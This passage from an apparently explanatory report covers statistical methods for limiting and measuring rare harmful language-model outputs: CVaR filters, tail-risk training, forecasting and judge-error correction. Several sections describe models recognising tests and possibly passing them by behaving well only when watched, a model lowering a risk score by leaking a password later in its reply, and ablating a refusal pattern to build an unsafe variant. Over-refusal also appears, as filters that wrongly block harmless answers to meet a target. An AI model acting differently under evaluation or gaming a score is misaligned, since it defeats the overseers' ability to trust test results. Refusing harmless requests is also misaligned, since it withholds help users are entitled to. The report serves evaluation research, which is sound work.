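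Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B. They used 6,000 prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. They set targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, for tails made up of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. CVaR stayed within the target throughout. Two older ways to calculate the bound also met the targets, but they were more conservative and needed more answers per prompt. The number of answers needed fell as the machine scores came closer to the human ratings.

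The experiment used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a copy of it retrained on skewed data as the machine rater. The confidence level is also approximate for a finite sample, although the two older bounds avoid that problem. A bigger limitation is that 6,000 calibration prompts are too few to measure much rarer outcomes. The worst 10% is 600 prompts, but the worst 1 in 10,000 would be less than one.

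### Prompts that change over time

The 2025 guarantee requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop that requirement and adjust the threshold after every answer. They use another formula for CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

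CVaR = the minimum over c of c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / t

The best c is VaR. For any fixed c, the rest of the formula is an ordinary average, which a system can track one answer at a time. After each answer, the method calculates c + max(X − c, 0)/t for that answer alone. It lowers the threshold if the result is above the target and raises it if the result is below. The method also updates c as it goes.

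The threshold falls much more after a toxic answer than it rises after a harmless one. Suppose the target is 0.1, the tail is the worst 15% and c is currently 0.05. A harmless answer gives a value of 0.05, which raises the threshold by 0.0025 with Chen and colleagues' step size. An answer with a toxicity of 0.5 gives 3.05, which lowers the threshold by about 0.15. One such answer cancels the increases from about 59 harmless ones.

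The CVaR of the first T answers exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. Similar methods for an ordinary average achieve a bound of a constant divided by T, which shrinks much faster. The constant in the CVaR bound is also large. With the worst 15% of answers as the tail, the bound falls below 0.01 only after roughly 2 million answers.

The new method performed much better than that in practice. In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1, whether the prompts were stable or the answers became more toxic over time. A fixed threshold from the 2025 method, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the target by filtering far more than necessary. In these tests, the new method therefore reduced needless filtering but did not improve protection.

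The method also needs a harm rating soon after each answer, which few services could get from people. And it learns from harm that has already happened, which may be acceptable for insults but not for instructions to make a pathogen.

### Training against the tail

Filters leave the model unchanged, but developers can also use tail risk in training. The usual safety method in training limits the average of a harm score. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe answers can offset harmful ones in this average, because the models that score harm often give safe answers negative scores, with the safest answers scoring lowest. For example, nine answers scoring −5 and one scoring 45 average zero, so they would satisfy a limit of zero. Counting every harmless output as zero, as expected loss does, prevents this offsetting, but harmless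 outputs still dilute the average.

Liu and colleagues instead train a model to improve its average score over the worst fraction of its possible answers to each prompt. Earlier work did this for one fixed fraction at a time, but this model takes the fraction as an input, so an operator can make it more or less cautious without retraining. They trained versions of Pythia-70M, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them by sampling 64 answers to each prompt. These are the results for Llama on a set of safety prompts, where a higher score is safer.

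| Training | Average score, worst 20% of answers | Average score, worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Fixed on the worst 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Fixed on the worst 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Adjustable | 8.68 | 9.44 |

Training on the worst 10% of answers made the worst 20% much safer than training on the worst 90% did, which is close to training on the average. On this measure, focusing on the tail involved no tradeoff, since the broader average improved too.

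In another task, Pythia-70M had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.66 on the worst fifth of its reviews, compared with 0.29 for a model trained on the worst 90%. But it scored lower on the worst 80% of its reviews, at 0.79 compared with 0.89. This lower score may be noise, since scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs.

None of these scores measures helpfulness, but *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did measure it in tests with Qwen2.5-3B. A model trained with a limit on average harm gave safe answers to 93% of test prompts, compared with 97% for one trained with CVaR weighting. But a separate model that scores helpfulness preferred the CVaR model's answers less often.

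The CVaR model also had a higher average harm score, even though more of its answers were safe. The other model presumably lowered its average partly by making safe answers even safer, which is the offset that Liu and colleagues describe.

Focusing on the worst answers doesn't always make a model less helpful. Chittepu and colleagues also tried four weightings that increase gradually towards the worst answers. With three of them, the models gave safe answers to about 96% of prompts and were about as helpful as the model with the limit on average harm. With the fourth, which increases in a straight line, the model gave safe answers to 94% of prompts and was less helpful. The CVaR model's safety advantage was small on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. An independent AI judge preferred the CVaR model's answers 29% of the time and those of the model with the limit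 on average harm 25% of the time, and called the rest ties.

Nobody has a good rule for choosing the tail fraction in training. Liu and colleagues leave the choice as an open problem and recommend that medical and legal services restrict users to a validated range. They never trained with a tail smaller than 10%. For a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a 10% tail would again measure only the average.

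### A separate limit for each severity

A developer can avoid choosing one tail fraction by comparing systems at every severity level. Chittepu and colleagues base their method on this comparison, called first-order stochastic dominance. One system dominates another if, for every severity level, its outputs exceed that level no more often than the other's do. The dominant system is then at least as good on expected loss, and on VaR and CVaR at every tail fraction.

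None of the three example systems dominates another. A has the most harmful outputs but none above severity 1, B has the fewest but their severity reaches 100, and C is in between on both number and maximum severity. Their ranking can therefore depend on the measure.

A developer can set the limit as a curve instead of a single number. The curve gives the highest acceptable frequency of harms at or above each severity, and the system's own exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call the risk, has to stay below it. If the developer sets a separate limit for each class of severity, it only needs to know which harms are worse, not how many times worse.

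Aviation uses this approach for the systems in large passenger aircraft. American and European guidance sorts failures into classes by their effect and gives each class its own limit.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
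| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The last limit comes from accident records. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a total limit of one catastrophic system failure per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the total equally among them. They also require that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is, partly because estimates of such small probabilities can be wrong.

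These numbers don't transfer directly to chatbots. A service with 10 million outputs a day produces a billion outputs in 100 days, so a limit of one catastrophic output per billion would allow three or four a year.

Industrial safety uses continuous curves called F-N lines to limit the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. For hazardous sites, the Netherlands has used a guide value of F = 0.001/N², which allows an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident with 50 or more deaths should happen less than once in 5,000 years at a single major site. Analysts often extend that point into a line on which F is proportional to 1/N. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times as strict, although the British figure is the limit of what is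 tolerable, not a target.

The steepness of the line determines how much extra weight large accidents get. The expected number of deaths is the frequency of accidents with at least one death, plus the frequency of those with at least two, and so on. If F, the frequency of accidents with at least N deaths, falls as 1/N², this sum has an upper limit. If F falls as 1/N, the sum grows without limit as the largest possible accident grows.

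For the three chatbots, suppose the limit on the share of outputs with severity s or more is either 0.0002/s or 0.0002/s².

| | Severity | Share of outputs | Limit of 0.0002/s | Limit of 0.0002/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| System B | 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| System C | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 125,000 |

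All three systems pass the first limit. A and B are both at exactly half of it, just as they tie on expected loss. Only A passes the second limit, which B exceeds by a factor of 50. Smooth lines like these need numerical severities because s appears in the formula. The aviation classes don't need them, but somebody still has to decide how much stricter each class should be than the one before.

Evans and Verlander (1997) criticised this kind of test in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argue that it can lead to unreasonable decisions because a system fails if it crosses the line anywhere, however far below the line it is everywhere else. System C, for example, does half as much total harm as A and produces a tenth as many harmful outputs, yet C narrowly fails the second limit at severity 5 while A passes.

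## What testing can show about each measure

Suppose a developer tests n outputs, chosen at random from a system's normal use, and finds none of them harmful. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test of 10,000 outputs finds no harmful ones, it shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is three times System A's actual rate.

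A service with 10 million outputs a day needs a harmful output rate of about 5 in a billion to keep its daily chance of any harmful output to 5%. Showing that it meets this target takes 3/0.000000005, or 600 million, clean outputs, which is about two months of output. Treating each day as a single test gives nearly the same answer, 59 clean days, because a service with a 5% chance of harm each day has just under a 5% chance of going 59 days without any. The same number applies to any family of outputs, so confirming a 5% limit on the chance of harm in a year would take 59 clean years.

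A system also needs a true rate far below the limit to pass such a test reliably. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 600 million outputs with no harmful ones. At a tenth, the chance is 74%. A developer can allow one harmful output, but this raises the upper bound to 4.7/n, so the test needs about 950 million outputs.

### The evidence each measure needs

The table shows how many clean outputs it takes to meet some example targets with 95% confidence, assuming that outputs are independent.

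| Measure | Target | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Per-output rate | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Harmful share of released answers | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 released answers |
| Any harmful output in one user's day (10 outputs) | 5% | about 600 |
| Any harmful output in the service's day (10 million outputs) | 5% | about 600 million |
| Expected loss, if severity can't exceed 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
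| Expected loss, if severity can't exceed 1 million | 0.0001 | 30 billion |
| VaR, worst 1 in 1 million | 0 | 3 million |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1 million, if severity can't exceed 100 | 5 | 60 million |

Testing the harmful share of released answers can take more requests than testing the per-output rate, because withheld answers don't count towards the 300,000 needed. Testing a system that releases one answer in ten would take 3 million requests.

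To bound expected loss, the developer has to multiply the upper bound on the rate by the highest possible severity, because any harmful outputs the test missed could be that severe. A higher maximum severity therefore requires a larger test, even if the system never produces anything near it.

VaR takes much less testing than CVaR. VaR is zero as long as no more than 1 in 1 million outputs are harmful, however severe the harm. If a harmful output could have a severity of 100, keeping CVaR to 5 means that at most a twentieth of the worst 1 in 1 million outputs can be harmful, which is 1 in 20 million of all outputs.

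### Forecasting from a small test

Few developers can test hundreds of millions of outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from a much smaller test by learning more from each query. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random output shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 1% elicitation probability and one with a one-in-a-billion probability will both usually look safe if the developer tries them once, but the first is much more dangerous.

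If a deployed system receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, three measures describe its risk:

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ

behaviour frequency = the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk is the familywise error rate with a separate probability for each query. It can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% probability of producing a harmful output, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above 0.1%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

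The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value tends towards one of three shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, they estimate the share S of queries that score at least that high. Under the Gumbel assumption, these points should lie close to a straight line:

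ln S = aψ + b

Setting S to 1/n, solving for ψ and converting ψ back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst of n queries. In an invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries.

| Share of queries scoring this high | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
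| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

The most dangerous query in the test produces a harmful output about once in 90 tries, but the most dangerous of 100,000 queries is forecast to do so about once in five.

Jones and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each topic. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

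Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that without generating any answers. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 real answers per query and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

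Later tests on newer models were less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The method's forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven.

One possible reason is that a small test contains none of the most dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and if those reveal little about the rare ones, no fitting method would help.

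Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They tried this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made the worst leaks much less likely. They tested this training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked larger versions of the model for such delayed leaks and found none.

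### Making rare failures common

Estimating a small elicitation probability takes many samples, because a harmful answer may appear only after thousands of tries. The earlier comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B comes from a test of five models by Angell and colleagues. For each model, the table gives the share of the 313 harmful queries that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One output per query | 10,000 outputs per query |
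|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one output per query, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 differ by only two in the number of queries that get a harmful answer (five against three). With 10,000 outputs per query, the gap is 47 percentage points. The ranking can also reverse. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at smaller numbers of outputs, but gave harmful answers to more of the queries when each had over 1,000 outputs.

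To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, sample its answers and then correct for the fact that it produces harm more often. To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, which reveals a pattern associated with refusal, and they partly remove that pattern. The estimate from k answers is

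(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge considers answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would.

For example, suppose the original model responds harmfully to a query once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the original model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. The unsafe version would produce about 250 harmful answers in 500. If each of those is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, the estimated rate for the original model is (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

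The ratio varies between answers. If the unsafe version rarely writes something that the original writes often, a single such answer can distort the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' word probabilities and by switching to the original model partway through an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

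This makes it easier to study a known query, but it doesn't find unknown ones. Small changes in wording also matter. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to trick the target model, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45%.

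They also used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst-query risk on unseen wordings. This test was easier than the one with real user prompts because they split the rewordings at random, so most unseen wordings were new versions of queries that the forecast had already used. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

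### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations assume a perfect judge. Suppose 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful output but wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000. Of 10 million outputs, it will correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so 99% of its flags are false. The measured rate is about 1 in 1,000, roughly 100 times the true rate. If the developer reduced the true rate by 90%, the measured rate would fall by less than 1%.

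Real judges are often much worse. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio models, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on answers from agents with memory and found 112 false alarms and 2 misses.

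Judges are less reliable on adversarial tests, where attacks can produce text unlike anything the judges were validated on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip on 6,442 human-verified samples from this setting. An attack can therefore appear more successful just because the judge wrongly flags more of its outputs as harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise violent content better than unsafe financial advice, and that their verdicts can change when someone translates or paraphrases the same answer.

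A developer can correct for these errors by having people label a subsample. Let f be the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags and r the share of harmful ones that it catches. Then

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

If the judge flags 12% of outputs, and the human labels indicate that it flags 5% of harmless outputs (f) and 90% of harmful ones (r), the estimated rate of harmful outputs is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in f and r. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, this 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the judge's raw score almost never did. Judging more answers eventually stops narrowing the interval, because the remaining uncertainty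 comes from the human labels.

Using the human labels directly can be better than using a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to do better than the same number of human labels alone.

The correction works particularly poorly for rare harms. In the earlier example, the judge flags 0.101% of outputs and f is 0.1%. If the developer estimates f at 0.095%, the corrected rate is 6 in 100,000, six times the true rate. If the estimate is 0.105%, the corrected rate is negative. To get within 50% of the true rate, the developer would need about 150 million labelled harmless outputs to estimate f, but only about 1.5 million labels to measure the rate without a judge.

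Having people check only the flagged outputs takes far less work. The judge would flag about 1,500 of those 1.5 million, and removing its false alarms would leave about 15 harmful ones. The judge's misses are harder to count. Even if people found no harm in a sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs, as many as 3 in 10,000 unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which is 30 times the true rate of harm. The developer could also run the judge on answers already known to be harmful, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones in real traffic.

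The image-sharing service Pinterest uses a more refined version of this approach to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Pinterest samples risky and widely seen items more often and gives each a smaller weight to compensate, so an item that is 20 times as likely to enter the sample counts for a twentieth as much. A language model labels the sample, and people check part of it. Dobi and colleagues found that false alarms matter more than misses when violations are rare, so they write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. They recommend the correction formula once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

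*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two error rates to test whether a system meets a limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the judge flags 5% of harmless outputs (f) and 90% of harmful ones (r). A system exactly at the limit would have 5.85% of its outputs flagged. The test subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which lowers the pass mark to about 4.7% with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful labelled examples. Even a system with no harmful outputs would then fail, because the judge would flag 5% of its outputs. If people instead labelled 1,100 of the system's own outputs for the developer and found no harm, the rule of three would put the rate of harmful outputs below 0.3%.

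Comparing two models adds another difficulty, because a judge may have different error rates on each. Suppose 2% of the first model's outputs are harmful and 1% of the second's. The judge catches 90% of harmful outputs from both, but it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless outputs and 7% of the second's, because the second explains its refusals at length. If the developer corrects both results using the first model's error rates, the estimated rates of harmful outputs are 2% and 3.3%, so the safer model looks worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in a test of two models' accuracy, where the corrected estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's errors separately for each model before sharing labels between them.

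### Tests that differ from real use

A test that finds no harmful outputs bounds the rate of harm only for the kind of traffic it sampled. Suppose a developer tests 300,000 outputs and finds none that are harmful, but the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use and gets a harmful answer 1% of the time. The true rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the upper bound from the test.

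Such gaps are hard to detect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. In their password experiment, testing only with the mildest kind of prompt more than quadrupled the squared error of the forecast. Attackers make this worse because they can change their prompts after seeing how the model responds.

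A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 detected tests 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

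Test recognition can bias results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The size of the effect is uncertain. In some experiments, changing models' awareness of tests also changed their safety behaviour, but adding or removing explicit remarks about a test had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

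If a model behaved perfectly in every test it recognised, and recognised 45.5% of tests regardless of the request, the measured rate of harm would be a little over half the true rate. That error is small compared with the error from a judge that inflates the rate 100-fold. But if the model recognised 99.9% of tests, the measured rate would be a thousandth of the true rate, and if it recognised every test, it could pass them all, however many were run.

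The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If the same unusual tasks come up in real use, the model will probably be just as suspicious of them there, so the test can still be representative. An artificial environment is a bigger problem because the model doesn't encounter it in real use.

A developer can avoid much of this mismatch by releasing the system to a small group and checking its real outputs, although harmful outputs could then hurt people. If the service with 10 million outputs a day started with a random 1% of its users, collecting the 300,000 outputs needed to test a per-output limit of 1 in 100,000 would take three days. Collecting the 600 million needed to test the 5% daily limit would take more than 16 years.

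## How each measure changes what developers do

A developer who has to meet a safety limit will look for the cheapest way to meet it, which doesn't always prevent harm. Few developers care only about meeting the limit at the lowest cost, but assuming that they do shows what each measure encourages them to do.

### Adding harmless traffic

System A produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its developer can halve the harmful share by preventing 500 of the harmful outputs or by adding 10 million trivial outputs, such as automatic greetings. Adding greetings is much cheaper but prevents no harm.

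| Measure for System A | Before | After adding 10 million greetings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of outputs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected loss per output | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a user gets a harmful output in a day | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Total harm a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding harmless outputs lowers average severity as easily as it lowers the harmful share. CVaR over a very small tail is harder to dilute, and in this example it would start to fall only if traffic grew more than 100-fold. The chance that a user receives a harmful output stays the same if the greetings go to existing users, but adding a million new users who receive only greetings would halve it.

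Padding does more damage when a filter sets its own threshold with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Suppose a batch contains 100 drafts, all harmful, and the target false discovery rate is 10%. The threshold for the lowest p-value is 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.001, and the chance that the filter releases anything is 10%. If the developer adds 900 greetings with p-values near zero, they take the first 900 ranks and raise the threshold for the next draft to 0.1 × 901/1,000, or about 0.09. About nine harmful drafts then get through, but they make up only 1% of the released answers. That 1% matches a theorem in the textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control*. If the tests are independent, the procedure's false discovery rate is the target multiplied by the share of null hypotheses that are true, which here is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

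A developer can lower its harmful rate by adding harmless traffic, such as greetings. A regulator can prevent this by measuring the rate separately for each type of request, then combining the rates using a fixed mix, such as last year's traffic. The mix has to change as people's use of the service changes, however, and each revision gives the developer a chance to argue for one that makes its rate look lower. It is simpler to publish the number of harmful outputs with every rate. Anyone who saw 1,000 harmful outputs both before and after the greetings were added would know that nothing had improved.

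California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles and their "disengagements", the times when a human driver took over. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, said that a company wanting to look better could drive many easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, accused companies of choosing routes and avoiding cyclists to keep disengagements down.

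That accusation comes from a competitor, and it doesn't show how much the figures changed. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Cruise's own miles per disengagement rose 134% in 2019. Its rival Waymo also said the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities.

California dropped the requirement in April 2026 for a different reason. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that disengagement reports gave no meaningful safety insights because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Counting those takeovers may also have discouraged caution, since a company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

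California's new autonomous vehicle rules require developers to report total miles, system failures, hard braking during testing, and cars stuck in traffic. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), stuck cars had become common, but the department knew of them only from news reports and social media.

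### Refusing more, serving fewer people and checking less

When a developer has to limit the chance of any harmful output, adding greetings doesn't help, but refusing requests does. System A's developer can meet a 5% daily target by stacking three filters, and has no reason to avoid the wrongful refusals they cause, because the target doesn't count them. Refusing every medical question might be even cheaper than running the filters.

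The remedy is a second limit, on wrongful refusals. China already sets one alongside its limit on harm. Together, three filters wrongly block about 3% of System A's harmless answers. Under a 2.5% limit, the developer couldn't use all three and would have to build a better filter or a better model. The refusal limit also needs a fixed denominator, because adding greetings, which no filter would block, lowers the refusal rate just as it lowers the harmful share.

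A limit on the chance of any harm also does little to reward partial progress. System A's first filter prevents 990 harmful outputs a day but leaves the service far from the target. The service meets the target when a second improvement cuts the average from 0.1 harmful outputs a day to 0.05, which prevents only one every 20 days. A developer who can't make the second improvement has no incentive to add the filter, unless there is also a limit on the number of harmful outputs.

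A developer can also comply by making each service smaller. Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day and 1 in 100 million is harmful, which gives it a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful output each day. If the developer splits it into two equal services, each has a 4.9% chance and meets the target, although the same people receive the same outputs. A regulator can prevent this by setting one limit for the whole market and giving each service a share proportional to its size.

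If the limit applies to the harmful outputs that the developer finds, the developer can meet it by checking less. System B produces 10 harmful outputs a day. If its developer reviews a random 1% of outputs, it will find at least one harmful output on 9.6% of days. If it reviews 0.5%, it will find one on 4.9% of days and appear to meet a target of 5% of days. The limit should therefore apply to an upper bound on the rate, which rises when the developer checks less. Finding no harm in 100,000 reviewed outputs shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, while finding none in 50,000 shows only that it is below 6 in 100,000.

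These three responses are predictions from arithmetic, not observations of AI companies.

### Cleaning up the sample

There is better evidence that a company improved the particular sample regulators looked at. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging it by searching its public ad library for scams. Its staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used most to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They soon found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

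Meta denies this was misleading. Its spokesman said the company deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. The deletions removed real scams but also made the searches a poor guide to the scams that remained. If the regulators' search terms found 1 scam ad in 20, deleting those ads would reduce the measured number to zero but the true number by only 5%.

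The documents also describe harm moving to places where nobody was measuring it. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers' identities, scam ads fell there, but Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. Taiwan's figures alone would therefore overstate how much the rule reduced scam ads overall.

An AI developer could score well on a known safety test by training a model to refuse the prompts in it. Outside testers can guard against this by keeping their prompts secret, replacing them often and drawing some at random from real traffic. A count of harm that can move between countries has to cover all of those countries.

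### Severity weights and hidden tails

A limit on expected loss gives a developer reason to start with the harms that cost least to prevent per unit of severity. Suppose preventing a rude answer of severity 1 costs $1, and preventing a dangerous answer of severity 100 costs $500. The developer will prevent the rude answers first, because they cost $1 per unit of severity instead of $5. That order is right if the severity scores are right. If the dangerous answer should have a severity of 1,000, preventing it costs only $0.50 per unit and should come first.

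A developer may find it easier to argue for lower severity weights than to prevent harm. It could halve System B's expected loss by persuading a regulator that the system's outputs have a severity of 50 instead of 100. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the weights before the results are known, and the developer should publish its counts at each severity level so that others can apply their own weights.

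A worse problem with VaR is that it gives a developer no reason to prevent the gravest harm. Suppose a service with 10 million daily outputs must keep its VaR at zero for the worst 1 in 10,000, which allows up to 1,000 harmful outputs of any severity. It produces 1,500 mild ones and 500 grave ones. The cheapest way to comply is to remove 1,000 of the mild ones. Moving staff from grave failures to mild ones might even make the grave failures worse.

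| | At the start | After removing 1,000 mild outputs | If the grave outputs also get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild outputs, severity 1 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Grave outputs | 500 of severity 100 | 500 of severity 100 | 500 of severity 200 |
| VaR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR | 50.5 | 50.5 | 100.5 |
| Total harm | 51,500 | 50,500 | 100,500 |

CVaR gives no credit for removing the mild outputs and doubles when the grave ones get worse.

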